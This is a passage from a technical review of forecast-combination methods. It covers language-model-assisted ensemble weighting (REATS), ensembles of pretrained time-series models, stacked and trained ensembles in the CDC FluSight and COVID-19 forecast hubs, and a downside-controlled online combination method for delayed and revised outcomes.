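However, the averages depend heavily on a few datasets. In the uneven pool, REATS reduced the error by 20 percent compared with weights fitted on the training data. Without the weather dataset, the reduction would be only 3.5 percent.

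It is also unclear how much the language model's reasoning contributes. REATS can change its weights for each forecast, whereas the fitted convex weights stay fixed across a dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, REATS clearly beat a neural network that also adapts its weights. But when they trained REATS to give weights without written reasoning, its average error in the uneven pool was 0.115, compared with 0.108 with reasoning and 0.135 for the best fixed weights. Most of the improvement over the best fixed weights therefore did not need the reasoning. In a test after the first training stage, leaving out the similar histories increased the error more than leaving out the reasoning did.

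Reasoning mattered more when the base forecasters changed. Zhang and colleagues trained REATS on small networks, then used it to combine pretrained models not included in its training. Its average error was 8 percent lower than that of weights fitted on validation data, but its error on road traffic was 67 percent higher. The language model doesn't need retraining for a new pool of forecasters, but the analyst must first run them on the training data to rebuild the collection of similar histories.

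### Combining pretrained forecasters

Pretrained models make up a growing share of the models that forecasters combine. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models had a lower overall quantile loss on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, than every statistical or neural baseline listed. Weighting all of these models equally would put much of the weight on the weaker ones. A pool of only the strongest pretrained models would be more even in accuracy, so fitted weights would improve less on equal weights.

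In *One-Embedding-Fits-All*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) represent each pretrained model by the kinds of series it forecasts well, match a new series to the closest models, and average the best few with equal weights. They report that this beat both individual models and a plain average on GIFT-Eval. It also saves computation because the other models never have to run.

Developers of pretrained models have also tried fitted weights. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten pretrained models that learns separate weights for each forecast window. Five of these models are different sizes of Toto, so their errors are probably closely correlated. According to *FACTS-MAS* (2026), Modi and Pan found in 2025 that stacking was one of several methods that reduced the variance and bias of a pretrained model's forecasts on a single electricity-load series.

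Equal weights are also still used. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) averages the quantiles of seven forecasters, or eight when weather data are available, including the pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The researchers chose the forecasters before looking at any test results. If a pretrained model's training data included the validation period, the overlap cannot increase its weight when weights are fixed and equal. Benchmark scores do not capture this advantage.

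## Stacked forecasts used in real time

When a forecaster registers a forecast before the outcome occurs, the model can't have trained on that outcome, and researchers can't adjust the method after seeing its score. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) calls real-time forecasting in collaborative hubs the gold standard for evaluating forecast models. A hub collects forecasts from many teams in a common format and usually combines them.

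Live forecasting also brings difficulties that most benchmarks leave out. Teams join, leave and skip weeks. Outcomes arrive late, and the agencies that publish them may revise them for months. The stacker therefore has to fit its weights to forecasts with gaps and outcomes that may still change.

### A stacked influenza forecast

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. In its early years, teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that involved influenza-like illness. Every week they gave probabilities for seven targets, nationally and for each of ten regions. Four targets were weekly percentages, and the others were the season's starting week, peak week and peak percentage.

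*Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a stacked forecast that four teams built for the 2017/18 influenza season. They pooled 21 models, including statistical time-series methods, simulations of disease transmission and two baselines that used only past seasons. Each model produced forecasts for the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17, using only data available at the time as far as possible. The teams then combined the models' forecast distributions using convex weights that maximised a log score on past seasons.

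Before running any cross-validation, the teams specified five weighting schemes and promised to submit the one with the highest score. The cross-validation left out one whole season at a time. The score is the geometric mean of the probability that a forecast gave to values close to the outcome. The table shows the four schemes with fitted weights; the fifth used equal weights.

| Weights vary by | Number of weights | Cross-validated score |
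|---|---|---|
| Model only | 21 | 0.400 |
| Model and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 42 | 0.406 |
| Model and target | 147 | 0.404 |
| Model, target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

The scheme with 1,617 weights did no better than the one with 21, so the teams submitted the version with 42. For the seasonal targets, six models received nearly all the weight. The most accurate single model received none, because it was itself a linear combination of other models in the pool.

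The 2017/18 season was one of the most severe in 15 years, and in some regions the peak was more than 20 percent above any earlier one. The stacked forecast scored 0.337, compared with 0.321 for CDC's unweighted average of 28 submitted models, which means it gave about 5 percent more probability to what happened. Over two thirds of CDC's 28 models were not in the stacked pool, so the weights alone may not explain the difference. But the stacked forecast also beat an equal-weight average of its own 21 models, and each of those models. It came second among the 29 challenge entries, behind a combination of human judgements.

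The score was well below the 0.406 from cross-validation. The unusual season probably explains much of the drop. The cross-validation score may also have been too high because the teams produced the training forecasts after the seasons had ended, although the organisers discouraged them from retuning their models for each season.

One live season cannot show that stacking will usually win. Each model issued about 2,500 forecasts over 33 weeks and 77 combinations of target and region, but they all concerned the same epidemic. If stacking and equal weights were equally good in the long run, stacking would still come out ahead in about half of all seasons. One season also cannot identify the best model, because ten of the 21 models beat the best overall model in at least one training season. CDC still found the result convincing enough to adopt the stacked forecast as its main one for 2018/19.

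### Learning the weights during a season

Fitting those weights required seven seasons of forecasts, and they stayed fixed for the eighth. In *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, McAndrew and Reich (2019) instead updated the weights every week, using only data from the current season. They could train only on the weekly targets, because CDC cannot determine when a season started or peaked until the summer. Even the weekly figures change as late reports come in, so the model that looks best on the first figures may not be best on the final ones.

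To limit the influence of unreliable recent data, McAndrew and Reich used a Bayesian prior that pulls the weights toward equality. The prior acts like a set of imaginary observations divided evenly among the models. The number of imaginary observations is a fixed fraction of the number of real ones, so the prior keeps its influence as data accumulate, whereas a typical prior loses it. If the fraction is 0.1, the prior adds 10 imaginary observations to 100 real ones and 20 to 200.

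In a test on seven past seasons, the adaptive weights beat equal weights and did about as well as fixed weights trained on all earlier seasons. This makes the method attractive for a new disease, though the test was a reconstruction, not a live trial.

### When training helped with COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began combining forecasts in April 2020, with no earlier epidemic waves to learn from. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compares trained combinations, which use past performance to choose or weight models, with untrained ones, which treat all models alike. Teams submitted quantiles for weekly cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The hub scored them by the weighted interval score, an average of quantile losses, where lower is better.

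The main trained method kept the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave model i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−θsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the model's score relative to a simple baseline. The hub re-estimated only θ each week, choosing the value that would have made the recent combined forecasts most accurate. With θ = 0 the weights are equal. With θ = 5, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 1.0. Ray and colleagues also tried fitting the weights directly to minimise the combination's error, which is closer to stacking. The best versions were about as accurate, but they were more sensitive to the length of the training window and the number of models.

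During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained combinations beat the untrained ones. Ray and colleagues then fixed their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained combinations still did better for deaths, where a few models were consistently good. Reported cases are a leading indicator of deaths, so the best models could anticipate turning points. Cases have no comparable leading indicator, and the trained combinations did worse than the untrained median at forecasting them.

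The trained forecast of cases had relied on a model called LNQ-ens1, which stopped contributing in June 2021. Much of the weight moved to another model, Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained combination then increased its weight just as it became the least accurate model, because a few weeks later it predicted continued growth while the wave was subsiding. The same thing happened with the JHUAPL-Bucky model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

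A shorter training window might not have prevented this. Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they were only weakly correlated from one week to the next. Capping any one model's weight at 0.2 or 0.3 would have greatly reduced the errors for cases, mostly near the peaks, and a cap of 0.3 would have made little difference for deaths. The hub adopted the 0.3 cap in January 2022, but it chose the cap after seeing those waves, so the improvement is not evidence from real-time use. No weighting was good enough for case forecasts more than one week ahead. The main ensemble stopped issuing them in September 2021 because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

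The most consistent finding favored the median over the mean. In February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths, which the data provider spread over earlier dates a week later. The spike led some models to produce forecasts that were far too high. If 24 models forecast 400 deaths and one forecasts 10,000, the mean is 784 but the median is still 400. The hub had already switched from an equal-weight mean to an equal-weight median in July 2020.

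### Missing forecasts and short histories

A hub's record of forecasts has many gaps, whereas a matrix of held-out forecasts usually has none. A model that skips the hardest weeks will have a misleadingly good average score, so Ray and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the forecasts both had made, then averaged the ratios of their scores.

Gaps also distort the weights when the hub issues a forecast. If a model is missing, the hub sets its weight to zero and scales up the others to sum to one. Suppose four models have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the first two skip a country, the other two get 0.5 each, although they earned only 0.2 each on their past records. A cap of 0.3 does not prevent this if the hub applies it before scaling.

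In the European hub, about half the models covered only a few locations. Choosing the ten best models overall therefore left many countries with only a few forecasts to combine, and the trained methods did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect that the missing forecasts caused this. They suggest including every model or fitting separate weights for groups of countries with the same contributors, but they did not test either change on the European data.

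New models raise a similar problem because they have no record on which to base a weight. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the COVID-19 method to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. They included a model only if it had submitted a forecast in every week of the training window. In 2022–23, this left between four and nine of the 26 models in the state-level combination. The pool changed so much from year to year that they restarted the weights each season, after six weeks of submissions. Influenza came early in 2022–23, so they could not compare all the methods before the peak.

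### Three later influenza seasons

Frutos and colleagues used forecasts that the teams submitted live, but they calculated the trained combinations afterwards. They tried weighted medians and weighted means with training windows of two, four and six weeks. The table shows each combination's error divided by the untrained median's error, so values below 1 mean training helped.

| Method and window | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
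|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one trained method beat the untrained median in every column, but with six tried per column, this is weak evidence that training helps. No method beat the median in all six columns. The two-week mean beat it in five, but had more than twice its error in the other.

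An analyst could not have known in advance which method would do best. The previous season's best method would have done 4 to 11 percent worse than the untrained median in three of four cases, and 3 percent better in the fourth. In one of the three worse cases, that method had barely beaten the runner-up the season before, and the runner-up would have done well. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows may suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. For now they favour the untrained median, which FluSight still used when they wrote.

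Untrained combinations have a good long-term record. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, report that CDC's ensemble was among the top performers in each of the ten seasons they studied, while no type of model was consistently best. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* ranks CDC's ensemble second in the first season and fifth in the next, and notes that even ensembles have difficulty when admissions change rapidly. For COVID-19 in 2024–25, the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the hub's ensemble the best score, 35.2, with the next-best model at 37.8.

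### Limiting losses when outcomes arrive late

An organisation that already issues a forecast may care more about avoiding a serious deterioration than about the average gain from combining. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) design a method for this purpose in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. The method pools the existing forecast with two corrected versions of it. One corrector learns from errors in the training data and then stays fixed, while the other keeps learning as outcomes arrive. A multiplicative update sets convex weights on the three forecasts, using only complete outcomes.

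If a correction makes the forecast worse, its weight shrinks and the combination returns to the original forecast. Suppose a corrected forecast has 65 percent more squared error than the original. With the learning rate of 0.1 and errors scaled so that the original's average is 1, each outcome multiplies the corrected forecast's relative weight by exp(−0.065), or about 0.94. After 200 outcomes, that weight is close to zero.

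Because of the delay, the initial weights stay in place until the first outcomes are complete. Kim and colleagues therefore set these weights by running the same updates on a held-out period before the test. In one test on exchange rates, starting from equal weights on the original and a harmful correction raised the error by 5.8 percent. When the weights were set on the held-out period, the combination matched the original from the first forecast.

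The experiments covered seven public datasets and four forecasting models, including Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM. The combination reduced the squared error by 4.0 percent on average and increased it by at most 0.15 percent in any of the 28 cases. Equal weights reduced the error by 1.5 percent on average but increased it by 9.1 percent in the worst case. The fixed corrector alone never increased the error but reduced it by only 2.2 percent on average. The regret bound for this kind of update does not guarantee that the combination's worst-case increase will be as small as it was in these experiments.

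Kim and colleagues also corrected the day-ahead electricity forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European countries. A provisional demand figure comes out within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. The table gives the change in squared error relative to the operator's forecast.

| Country | Average revision | Learn and score on provisional data | Learn on provisional, score on settled | Learn on settled data 30 days late, score on settled |
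|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

On provisional data, the combination improved the forecast in every country. In Denmark, where the operator's forecast was the most accurate, using only the corrector that keeps learning would have raised the error by 85 percent. But when Kim and colleagues scored the same forecasts on settled data, the combination made the forecast worse in three countries. A revision adds the same amount to every forecast's error, and convex weights cannot remove this shared bias.

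Learning from the settled data restored the gains, even with a 30-day delay. Much of the improvement in Italy probably came from learning the typical size of the revision. Multiplying the operator's forecast by a fixed ratio for each hour of the day reduced the error there even more, by 82 percent. In Denmark, where the ratio had drifted, the same adjustment raised the error by 66 percent.

The protection failed in some extensions. Kim and colleagues added a fourth forecast, which corrected the original by its average recent error. The mean gain on the provisional electricity data rose from 13.7 to 20.9 percent, but the result for Denmark became 5.0 percent worse than the operator's forecast. The added forecast had done well in the held-out period, so it started with 60 percent of the weight, and the losses came before the first test outcomes could reduce that weight. On exchange rates with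 a longer horizon, too little held-out data led to poor starting weights, which increased error by 23 percent. Kim and colleagues could not test a 90-day delay on the electricity data because setting the starting weights would have used 291 of the 297 held-out days.

These tests replay archived data, and the electricity records end in January 2019. The archived provisional figures may include some later corrections that an operator would not have had at the time. Kim and colleagues consider epidemic surveillance one of the most informative places to test the method next, because health agencies revise their figures repeatedly.
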